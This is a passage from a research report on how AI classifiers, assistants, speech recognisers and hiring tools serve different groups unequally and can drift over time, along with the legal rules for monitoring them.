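Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the services often treat the name of a group as a sign of hate, and that they wrongly flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate.

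The groups that fare worst differ between systems. Four of the five services did best on sentences about women, but OpenAI's did worst on them. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight language models and found that, on average, they were worst at recognising hate against women and best at recognising hate against LGBTQ+ people. The two studies used different texts, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a platform that switches classifiers can't assume the new one will do worst on the same groups as the old one.

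*PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a widely used open classifier, had an F1 score of 85.5% on a hate speech benchmark, but that its scores for the best and worst identity categories differed by 11.3 points. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages, so a website that used one threshold for every language would have wrongly removed more German posts.

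These tests all examine classifiers, but a platform's moderation decisions also depend on its staff and policies. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied those decisions in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They sampled a total of 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, and had native speakers label them. Five months later, they checked which tweets had disappeared.

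Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including those their writers had deleted. The rate ranged from 9% in Portuguese (3 of 32 hateful tweets) to 26% in English (15 of 58). Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to be removed than other tweets, so Twitter or the writers probably removed most of the missing hateful tweets for other reasons. This gap did not differ significantly between languages, but with so few hateful tweets, the study could have missed moderate differences.

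Tonneau and colleagues found clearer differences when they tested detection. Classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages, and they did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English has better resources. The team then simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and human reviewers check the highest-scoring ones. With the staff numbers Twitter had reported, this system would have meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, but would have left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese almost unmoderated. A platform could therefore create group-specific drift by moving reviewers from one language to another, even if vocabulary and the classifier stayed the same.

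### Studies that combine groups and time

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, come closest to measuring how classifier performance declines over time in different languages. For each of five datasets, they trained a classifier on the oldest 70% of posts and tested it on the newest 15%. They compared the results with those from a random split, in which training and test posts come from the same period. The table gives the loss in F1 for a standard language model trained on each dataset.

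| Language | Period covered | Subject | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33 months | sexism and racism | 16.9 points |
| English | 10 days | abuse in general | 0.5 points |
| Italian | 26 months | immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 9.7 points |
| Spanish | 10 months | hate speech in general | 0.8 points |
| Chinese | 8 years | sexism | 0.7 points |

These results don't show that abuse changes faster in English than in Chinese. The two English datasets differ from each other about as much as the first one differs from the Chinese one. The datasets also differ in period, targets and collection method. Part of the largest loss may come from a few prolific writers. Hartmann and colleagues report that a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in that dataset, and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A random split puts the same person's tweets in both the training and test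 data, which makes the comparison score too high.

Later work has not filled the gap. *ParsHate* (2026) covers ten years of Persian posts. A classifier scored above 88 on posts from 2020 to 2022, but only between the mid-50s and mid-60s on posts from 2013 to 2015. This test runs backwards in time, whereas a deployed classifier processes posts that are newer than its training data. Justen and colleagues found little or no loss when they tested backwards, so the two directions can give very different results.

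*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier benchmark and compared the results by targeted group. The results were broadly similar, except for texts about gay people. Among these, the Perspective detector correctly flagged 87 hateful texts but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including praise. Almost every other detector also failed on this group. Since different companies and researchers built the detectors, a problem with the test sentences or their labels seems more likely than all of the detectors drifting at once.

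The services themselves can also change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when an old set of texts was run through Perspective again in February 2023, average toxicity scores were 34% lower than in 2020. This average could hide different changes for different groups. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their tests by group in 2024 and got consistent results, but only about three months separated the tests.

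Some studies show that moderation classifiers get worse as language changes, and others show that they serve groups unequally at a given moment. The claim that gaps between groups widen over time combines these findings but doesn't follow from them. If a classifier already misses most coded abuse against one group, new code words can't make it much worse for that group, and worse performance for other groups would narrow the gap.

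A direct test would be to run one frozen classifier on random samples of posts from successive years and calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each group. Labelling is the main obstacle. Detecting a fall in the true positive rate from 90% to 85% takes about 680 hateful posts per period. At the rate of hateful tweets Tonneau and colleagues found in Portuguese, reviewers would have to read about 640,000 random tweets to find that many.

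### What European platforms report

Platforms hold far more labelled moderation decisions than any outside researcher, and European law makes them publish some of what they know. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to report the accuracy indicators separately for each of the 24 official languages of the member states.

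Under rules that took effect in July 2025, platforms report in a standard template that includes accuracy, precision (positive predictive value) and recall (the true positive rate). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first such reports from eight large platforms, which cover the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

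Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Belgium's figures combine Dutch and French, so the national average could hide a decline in one language. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts. Even full compliance with the law would leave out many groups, since Arabic, Turkish and Russian are not official EU languages, and the law does not require figures by dialect or by the target of abuse.

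Overall accuracy looks excellent, but recall looks very uneven. The last column of the table gives the share of violating cases, derived from the three reported numbers.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | at most 2% |
| YouTube, user posts | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
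| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | no share fits |

YouTube's figures for user posts describe a system that finds 0.15% of violations and is 99% accurate. Both can be true if violations are rare. For example, if 1% of a million posts break the rules, the system finds only 15 of the 10,000 violations, but it is still about 99% accurate if it doesn't wrongly flag any of the other 990,000 posts.

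| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 15 | 9,985 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts | 2 | 989,998 | 990,000 |

The classifier finds 15 of the 10,000 violating posts, so its recall is 0.0015. It wrongly flags two harmless posts, so its precision is 0.88, close to the reported value. It makes 9,987 errors in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.0%, about the same as that of a system that flagged nothing. The reported accuracy of 98.92% fits a violating share of 1.08%.

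YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% probably measures something narrower than the share of violations its automated systems find, so it doesn't follow that YouTube leaves up nearly all the violating material on its site. YouTube reported about 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the same six months. If automated systems had taken most of them while finding only 0.15% of violations, there would have been at least eight billion violations. Trujillo and colleagues also question how to interpret the recall figure.

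The last column of the platform table comes from rearranging the definitions:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)].

TikTok apparently measured accuracy on a set of cases in which 96% broke the rules, perhaps because the classifier had already picked them out. YouTube seems to have used something closer to a random sample of posts. Comparing their accuracy figures therefore gives almost no evidence of which classifier is better. Snapchat's three numbers cannot all describe the same set of cases, though they might be averages over several countries or systems.

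Accuracy is nearly useless for detecting drift in content moderation, even within a single language. If 1% of posts violate the rules and recall falls from 52% to zero, accuracy falls by only about half a point. Precision is hard to compare between languages because it depends on how common violations are. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.60% of French tweets were hateful and 0.11% of Portuguese ones. A classifier that caught half of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the others in both languages would have a precision of 23% in French and 5% in Portuguese.

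### Appeals and automation rates

Appeals offer a partial check on the reported precision. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that when a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it admits the removal was wrong. If it removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong, regardless of who chose to appeal. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures, so the platform should subtract a share to account for them.

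This method could reveal a serious problem in one language without any new labels, but it can't show that a language is well served, because reviewers may misread a reclaimed word just as the classifier did. Appeals, like other complaints, also depend on how readily each group makes them. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory but no results. They also note that the Digital Services Act does not define "accuracy" or require platforms to declare a target in advance, so outsiders have no fixed standard for judging the figure.

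The same law requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built a tool that can track such records continuously and compare groups. They tried it on the Google Play Store's decisions from December 2025. Throughout the month, the store handled over 90% of decisions about Italian and English content automatically. For German the share varied widely and often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends, perhaps because fewer German-speaking reviewers were at work.

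This difference between languages was measured over time in a live system, but it concerns how the store made its decisions, not whether they were right. More human review might mean that German users got more careful treatment, or that the classifier performed poorly on German and more decisions needed a human. *FairMon* can also compare true positive rates if someone supplies the correct answers, as the team showed with records of criminal reoffending. The EU database has neither correct answers nor entries for abusive posts that a platform left up.

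Even the reported automation rates may be misleading. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions in the database as manual, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, while reporting extensive automation elsewhere. A sudden change in a platform's automation rate might therefore reflect only a change in how the platform labels its decisions.

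Comparable reports over several years would be more useful. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that earlier reports differed in format and categories, so the standard series begins with the second half of 2025. The largest platforms must report twice a year. Facebook and Instagram have published starting values for every official language. A later fall in recall in one language but not in others would be direct evidence of group-specific drift, provided that Meta keeps its definitions and its sampling method for posts the same.

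## AI assistants and models that change behind their names

Later events show whether a risk score was right. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to assess because people ask it for recipes, translations, legal explanations and comfort, and two quite different replies to the same request can both be good. Someone has to decide what counts as a good reply before anyone can calculate the assistant's accuracy for a group of users.

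People disagree about the quality of exchanges with ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI economists and Harvard's David Deming, used an automated system to classify conversations (1.5 million, according to OpenAI). In a critique with the same title, Thoughtful Technologist says that when human raters judged the quality of a sample of exchanges, their agreement was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

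Labels are also scarce because few users rate replies. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the study it covers used an automated classifier to judge from users' next messages whether they were satisfied. Someone who thanks the assistant for a wrong answer would probably count as satisfied. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons, concludes that the interface encourages quick individual ratings but discourages feedback from groups. Speakers of a dialect who all encounter the same fault therefore have no easy way to report it together.

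Users rarely say which groups they belong to, and both the users and the model can change between two measurements. A hospital can freeze its own model and study the effect of new patients, but a company that uses a model hosted by a provider cannot do this.

### Who uses an assistant, and for what

The makeup of ChatGPT's user base has changed a great deal. Quartz reports that about 80% of users had typically masculine first names when ChatGPT was released, but more than half had typically feminine ones by June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues also found faster growth in lower-income countries.

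A change this large in the mix of groups can move an average satisfaction score, just as it can move average accuracy. If 80% of men's conversations and 75% of women's go well, a rise in women's share of conversations from 20% to 50% lowers the average by 1.5 points.

Overall satisfaction also depends on the mix of requests. According to eDiscovery Today, satisfied follow-ups outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than four to one by mid-2025. The ratio was seven to one for self-expression, but about two to one for technical help and for images and other media. United Nations University notes that satisfaction is highest for personal matters and lower for tasks that require precision.

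Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their full ChatGPT histories and stated their age and gender. Over three years, the share of conversations used for personal expression rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. It also rose within individual users, so the mix of requests would change even in a study that followed the same people.

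A ratio of seven to one means about 88% of rated follow-ups are satisfied, and two to one means about 67%. If an assistant had only these two kinds of conversation, and the expressive kind grew from 5% to 20%, average satisfaction would rise by about three points, which would almost completely hide a three-point decline in both kinds.

Breaking an average down by topic helps only if the topics match what people do. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that OpenAI's 24 topics merge several uses that matter locally, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. If a model got worse at Urdu translation, the average for the broader topic might not show it. The study did not measure the quality of replies. Its participants did paid online tasks and two thirds of them were men, so each topic's share of use may not hold for other users.

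### The same audit, a year later

An auditor can find out whether a model has changed by holding the requests fixed. Facchini did this with a made-up investment fund, for which a language model read a pitch for a new company and decided whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied.

The names suggested a man or a woman from one of six origins, such as White American, French or Roma. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half a less famous university in the same country. Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, which makes 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using six different pitches in the last run. The three runs totaled 248,400 calls.

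This measures bias in how a model judges people, not the quality of service to its users. The user is the fund, and founders never talk to the model. The results are only indirectly relevant to service quality, because they show how much a deployed model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

Only one of the four models in the first audit was still available in the same way a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired its model, and the platform Facchini used to call DeepSeek-V3.1 had withdrawn it. OpenAI still served GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, though it announced in October 2026 that it would shut the model down in January.

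On both dates, GPT-4.1 invested more in founders from famous universities, but the difference shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. An advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over White American ones vanished. Five weeks later the university effect was 0.38, so the model was fairly steady over that shorter interval.

Almost all of the decline came from one pair of universities. The advantage of Harvard over the University of Utah fell from about €29,000 to €18,000, while the advantages of Oxford and Tsinghua over their counterparts barely moved. An auditor who reported only the average would have described a modest change everywhere instead of a large one in a single comparison. (Facchini found this in an exploratory analysis.)

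The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one effect. Tested together, the nine effects of name and university differed between the two years (p = 0.005). For the university effect alone, the p-value, corrected for testing nine effects, is 0.029 if every call counts as separate evidence, but 0.585 in a test of whether the change would hold for other founders' names. The second p-value is much higher because the 5,400 calls reused the same 36 names.

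The audit also does not show why GPT-4.1 changed. Facchini sent identical prompts both times but did not record in 2025 which model version had answered. OpenAI might have changed how it ran the same model or put a different model behind the name. Facchini also developed the hypotheses for this comparison after collecting the data.

### What carried over to the replacements

When a model is withdrawn, organisations using it usually move to the provider's next one. The preference for famous universities persisted after every such move, though its form sometimes changed. It appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers.

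| Provider | Gap between famous and other universities, old model | New model | Gap in standard deviations, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37, 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42, 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24, 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23, 0.51 |

A refusal to invest counts as zero in these amounts. Only the change in DeepSeek's gap remains significant after correction for all the comparisons between old and new models. Its old model funded founders from famous universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its new one 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount invested fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Anyone who had chosen this second gap as the measure of bias in 2025 would have reported an improvement.

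For Mistral, the gap in euros changed little, but the gap in standard deviations more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less. A measure that divides by the spread of the results can therefore grow even when the groups are no further apart. For all providers except OpenAI, the comparison also combines a new model with a year's delay.

Claude Fable 5.1's university effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in just five weeks, between the last two audits, although its name and version record did not change. This rise survived the strict test. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also drifted from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, and Facchini treats that model as unstable. Each model had only one repeat, so the normal variation between runs is unknown, even for Claude.

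The size of the effect also depended on the pitch. For models other than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest effect across the six pitches was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. So a fixed set of prompts needs variety, or its result may apply to only one prompt.

Providers' documents do little to help auditors notice when a model changes. Facchini found stated notice periods ranging from none to six months. In both cases where the stated period could be compared with practice, the provider gave less notice than promised. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a list of changes on its website. Facchini advises regulators to require new audits when a model changes. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids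 the problem, because it decides when to replace the model.

### Sixteen speech recognisers and the accents they miss

Voice assistants and dictation software depend on speech recognition, whose output can be checked against a correct written transcript. The usual measure is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

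In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer systems serve different accents more equally. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap in error ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern English speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and mainstream American speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

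The gap shrank significantly with later release dates in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the system that did best on Vietnamese English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap between Irish and southern English speakers fell at first but then grew with each of the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period.

With only 16 systems, however, a correlation has to be about 0.5 in size to count as significant. The results for the other six sets therefore do not show that the gaps stayed the same, and some may have shrunk modestly.

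Metzger and colleagues also looked at setbacks, averaging the percentage-point increase in error rate across every pair of systems in which the newer one did worse.

| Recordings | Accent with the highest error | Its average setback | Average setback for the standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Unscripted descriptions | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| One short passage | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
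| British and Irish speech | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Hearing-test sentences, first list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Hearing-test sentences, second list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference was significant in every set except the short passage and the British and Irish speech. The unscripted set is still weak evidence, because its only standard speaker was a member of the research team. An accent with a high error rate also has more room for large swings. If every system's errors rose or fell by a quarter, the accent with the highest error rate would have the largest increases in percentage points.

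The largest setback, 65 points, was for native speakers of Nkore, a language of Uganda. It is the difference between OpenAI's Whisper large v2, from 2022, and Meta's MMS, a 2023 system for more than 1,000 languages. These are rival products with different aims, so Whisper's users did not receive MMS as an update. But a developer who switched to MMS for the extra languages could have made an app nearly useless for these speakers.

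Developers could easily miss such losses. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 uses of test sets in the systems' technical reports, and only 12 used sets designed to cover a variety of accents. Nvidia's Canary topped a public leaderboard with an error rate of about 5%, but on one list of sentences it made more mistakes with Nkore speakers than the first Whisper had three years earlier.

The study measures a gap that persists across releases, which is not evidence that a deployed speech recogniser gets worse with age. The recordings did not change, so a frozen system will score the same on them every year, apart from small random variation. To measure ageing, researchers would have to test one old system, such as the 2022 version of Whisper, on new recordings from each accent in successive years. They could then see whether new words or ways of speaking increase errors more for some groups than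 for others.

### Chatbots and users who write in dialect

Everyone who writes to a chatbot uses some variety of a language, even though few people state their race in a request. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a chatbot works equally well for all these varieties. An auditor collects realistic requests, rewrites them in several dialects, sends them to the chatbot and scores the replies on criteria that suit the chatbot's purpose.

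Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts in Standard American English and five other varieties. They recorded whether each reply was incorrect and whether it expressed uncertainty, for instance by asking for clarification. Replies to African American, Indian and Singaporean English were incorrect significantly more often than replies to Standard American English, and typing mistakes in the prompts made the problem worse.

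A missing "is" caused many of the failures. When a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time. When the verb was missing, as is common in African American and Singaporean English, Rufus failed 69% of the time and searched for other products instead. This error rate is a clear and direct measure of how well the assistant serves users.

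A program wrote the dialect versions by applying grammatical rules, so the result may not hold for real speakers, who also choose different words. The audit also covers only one point in time. Amazon could have fixed the problem with the missing verb since then, or introduced a new one, and only a repeat audit would show whether it has.

Stating an identity can affect replies as well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, told models that the user was, for example, a teenager, a Hindu or unemployed, and then asked factual questions. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 varied by up to 3.8% across 18 identities. On a harder test of general knowledge, a typical identity's score differed from the average by 0.35 points with Llama 3.3 but by almost 4.5 with gpt-oss-20B. If an organisation replaced Llama 3.3 with gpt-oss-20B,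 the gap between its users could therefore become much larger, though only if the model's input stated or suggested their identities.

### Training stages compared by dialect

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to comparing versions of a model by their users' language. They studied ten open model families whose developers had released a copy after each stage of *post-training*, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In one stage, the model imitates good replies, and in another it learns from pairs of replies in which the developers have marked one as better.

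Native speakers wrote 287 requests and versions of them in several varieties of English. Kou and colleagues measured how closely the models' replies matched each variety. A score of 100% means replies to the dialect and standard versions differed as much as the requests did, and 0% means they did not differ at all. In one model, OLMo-2-7B, the score for British spelling fell from 17% before post-training to 12% after imitation training and 6% after training on pairs. For African American English, it began at 2% and fell to about zero.

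Almost everyone therefore received standard replies, but the training on pairs had not treated all varieties alike. To detect this, the team took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English. They calculated how much a training stage had changed the log-probability of each, averaged over its words and word fragments:

matching bonus = (change for matched reply − change for standard reply, after a dialect request) − (the same difference, after a standard request).

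A positive bonus means the stage made the model more likely to match that kind of user. After adjustments for length and for how likely each reply had been before the stage, the bonus was higher for British and Australian spelling than for African American and Singaporean English in all ten families. The difference averaged 0.02, or about 2% in probability per word or word fragment. The evidence was weaker under the team's original analysis plan, with the effect in the expected direction in nine families but clear in only two.

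This study is about style, and a user may well prefer an answer in Standard English. A model could answer a medical question perfectly without imitating the person who asked. But the study does show that training can have unequal effects even when the replies look similar. We don't know whether those effects ever make a later version less useful to someone.

Changes outside the model can also affect languages differently. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) asked Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini election questions in ten languages and found major inconsistencies in when the chatbots refused to answer. Evidence from Copilot's web page suggests that Microsoft had added a separate layer to block such answers in May 2024. Such a layer lets a provider change what speakers of one language receive without retraining the model.

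Facchini repeated the same test over time but measured bias towards founders. Harvey and colleagues did measure service to users, but only once. None of these studies tracks how well successive versions of a deployed assistant answer different groups of users, so it remains unknown how often an update helps most users and harms a few.

### A monitoring design

An organisation could combine these methods to test its own assistant. It would need a fixed set of prompts for each group and a regular sample of real conversations.

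1. **Ask members of each group to write prompts.** They should write requests they would really make, in their own words. Harvey and colleagues call this the gold standard. For some prompts, a second version in the standard language, with the same content and tone, would separate the effect of dialect from that of subject.
2. **State the criteria before seeing any replies.** For a shopping assistant these might be whether the answer is correct, whether it deals with the right product and whether the assistant refused. Several people should score each reply, including members of the group.
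3. **Measure ordinary variation.** Staff should run the set several times in one week and again a month later, so that they know how much scores move when nobody has announced a change.
4. **Rerun the set at every version change.** They should also run it monthly, because a provider may change a model silently, and record the exact prompts, settings and version each time.
5. **Score a sample of live conversations on the same criteria.** Users who agree to take part can state their own group, as in the study of donated ChatGPT histories.

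Fixed prompts make changes easier to detect because the two versions' replies to the same prompt can be compared directly. With different requests in each period, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% good replies takes about 680 requests per group in each period. If the same prompts go to both versions, and 7% of replies change from good to bad and 2% from bad to good, about 280 prompts are enough. The prompts should still come from many writers, for the same reason that Facchini's 5,400 calls could not make up for having only 36 names.

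Scorers may become stricter or more lenient over the years. Staff can keep this from looking like drift by saving old replies and mixing them with new ones, so that scorers do not know which version produced each reply.

For voice assistants, the set would consist of recordings. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, built a useful example from 120 sentences in 24 artificial voices and ten speaking styles. They regenerated 1,200 of the recordings to estimate how much results vary by chance, and subtracted that variation when comparing voices. But all the voices came from one speech generator, so real speakers should record at least part of the set.

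### What each part would miss

A fixed set of test prompts cannot detect a change in the users. If young people in one city adopt new slang, last year's prompts will not contain it, and the scores will stay level while the service gets worse for them. The set may also leave out long conversations and the personal history that some assistants remember. If a provider obtains the prompts and trains on them, the scores will rise without any benefit to the people who wrote the prompts.

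Live conversations include new slang and new uses, but they make it hard to separate changes in the model from changes in the requests. They also leave out people who have given up on the assistant. Those who still use it may have learned to avoid their dialect, in which case the records would show good service but not the extra effort. Small groups will have few conversations, and the people who agree to share theirs may not be typical.

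The two parts are more informative together.

| Group's score on fixed prompts | Group's score in live conversations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| falls | falls | the new version serves the group worse |
| steady | falls | the group's requests or language have changed |
| falls | steady | users have adapted or left, or the prompts are out of date |
| steady | steady | no sign of drift among remaining users |

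The organisation can go further by commissioning a new set of prompts from each group every year. It can then split the change in a group's score:

change in score = (new model on old prompts − old model on old prompts) + (new model on new prompts − new model on old prompts).

The first bracket is the effect of the new model, and the second is the effect of new requests. Suppose the old model gave good replies to 88% of a group's old prompts, and the new model gives good replies to 86% of those prompts and 81% of this year's. The score has fallen by seven points, two because of the model and five because of what people now ask or how they write. The organisation can calculate this even if the provider has retired the old model, since it already has the old model's replies. The calculation assumes that this year's writers resemble last year's.

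Criteria chosen in advance can miss a fault that moves to something they do not cover, as when DeepSeek's bias shifted from the amount invested to the decision to invest. Similarly, an assistant might stop giving one group wrong answers but start giving it shorter ones. Members of each group should therefore also read some replies without a checklist and report anything that seems worse than before.

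## What the rules require to be checked, and when

Few organisations have to test an assistant separately for each group of its users, but some laws require checks on automated decisions about people. To find group-specific drift, a check has to measure performance by group and happen soon after the decline begins. A law's usefulness for this purpose therefore depends on whether it requires anyone to report performance by group, how often, and what triggers a new check between reports.

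### New York's yearly audit

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced this since July 2023. Auditors must compare how often the tool selects or highly scores applicants of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. They may leave out of the comparison any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

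The audit therefore compares selection rates across groups but doesn't measure accuracy. If good applicants from one group start to look different from those in the past, a frozen tool may reject many of them while still selecting the same share of the group, and the next audit would show the same result as the last. Nothing triggers a new audit within the year. Facchini notes that relying on one result for that long assumes the tool stays fairly stable.

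### The European AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The 2024 text requires providers to state in the instructions for use, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Two other provisions cover the period after launch.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, when someone substantially modifies the system. A change in the people it is used on does not count as a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life, which could reveal drift even when the model itself has not changed. But as Liu points out, the article does not specify what should trigger a review.

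In practice, neither duty is likely to bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many frozen models will be exempt even then. If a provider has put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without new obligations unless it significantly changes the design. (The 2024 text sets a separate deadline, in 2030, for systems meant for public authorities.) A provider that learns its old model has got worse for one group could have a reason not to repair it, because the repair might bring the whole system under the Act.

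The amendment also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance may largely determine whether providers break down their performance data by group.

### Colorado's two laws

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required organisations that used high-risk AI to complete an impact assessment at launch, every year, and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. The assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination, list any performance measures, and describe monitoring after launch. The organisation also had to review each system every year to ensure that it was not causing discrimination. If it discovered that a system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

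The act did not say which measures to use or require accuracy figures for each group, so an employer could have met the requirement on metrics with either a table of error rates by race or a single average.

Nobody ever had to comply with the act. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April. In May the governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which drops both the impact assessment and the yearly review.

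Colorado's new AI law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it. Developers must notify the organisations that use their tools of any material update, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings that are likely to affect its performance. They must also keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years.

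An applicant rejected for a job or loan with the help of such a tool can ask for its version number and a human review. This might correct a mistake in one case, but it does not show whether the tool makes more mistakes about people like the applicant. The attorney general might see a pattern across many complaints, but the state budgeted only $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for the law's first year.

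Existing discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to look for gaps between groups, though a record of a gap could also help someone who sues them.

### Medical devices in the United States

The new Colorado law exempts medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from its main duties. The FDA's system responds mainly to changes in the device. A manufacturer generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has approved a plan for that change in advance. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A model that gradually gets worse for one group may never cause an event that a doctor would recognise as a malfunction.

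According to Dolin and colleagues, FDA guidelines emphasise monitoring performance in real use with statistically valid methods. But guidelines are recommendations, and the review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of registered AI tools suggests that most manufacturers had not planned for monitoring.

| Rule | Performance by group | Regular check | Trigger for a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
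| New York, Local Law 144 | selection rates, not accuracy | every year | none |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | where appropriate, in the instructions for use | continuous data collection, with no set review | substantial modification |
| Colorado, 2024 act (never in effect) | risk of discrimination, with no set measure | every year | substantial modification |
| Colorado, 2026 law, from January 2027 | none | none | none, but developers must announce material updates |
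| FDA, medical devices | no general duty after release | no general schedule | significant change to the device |

None of these rules requires regular reports of accuracy for each group after launch. The Digital Services Act comes closer by requiring the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation by official language.

### Group monitoring and sensitive data

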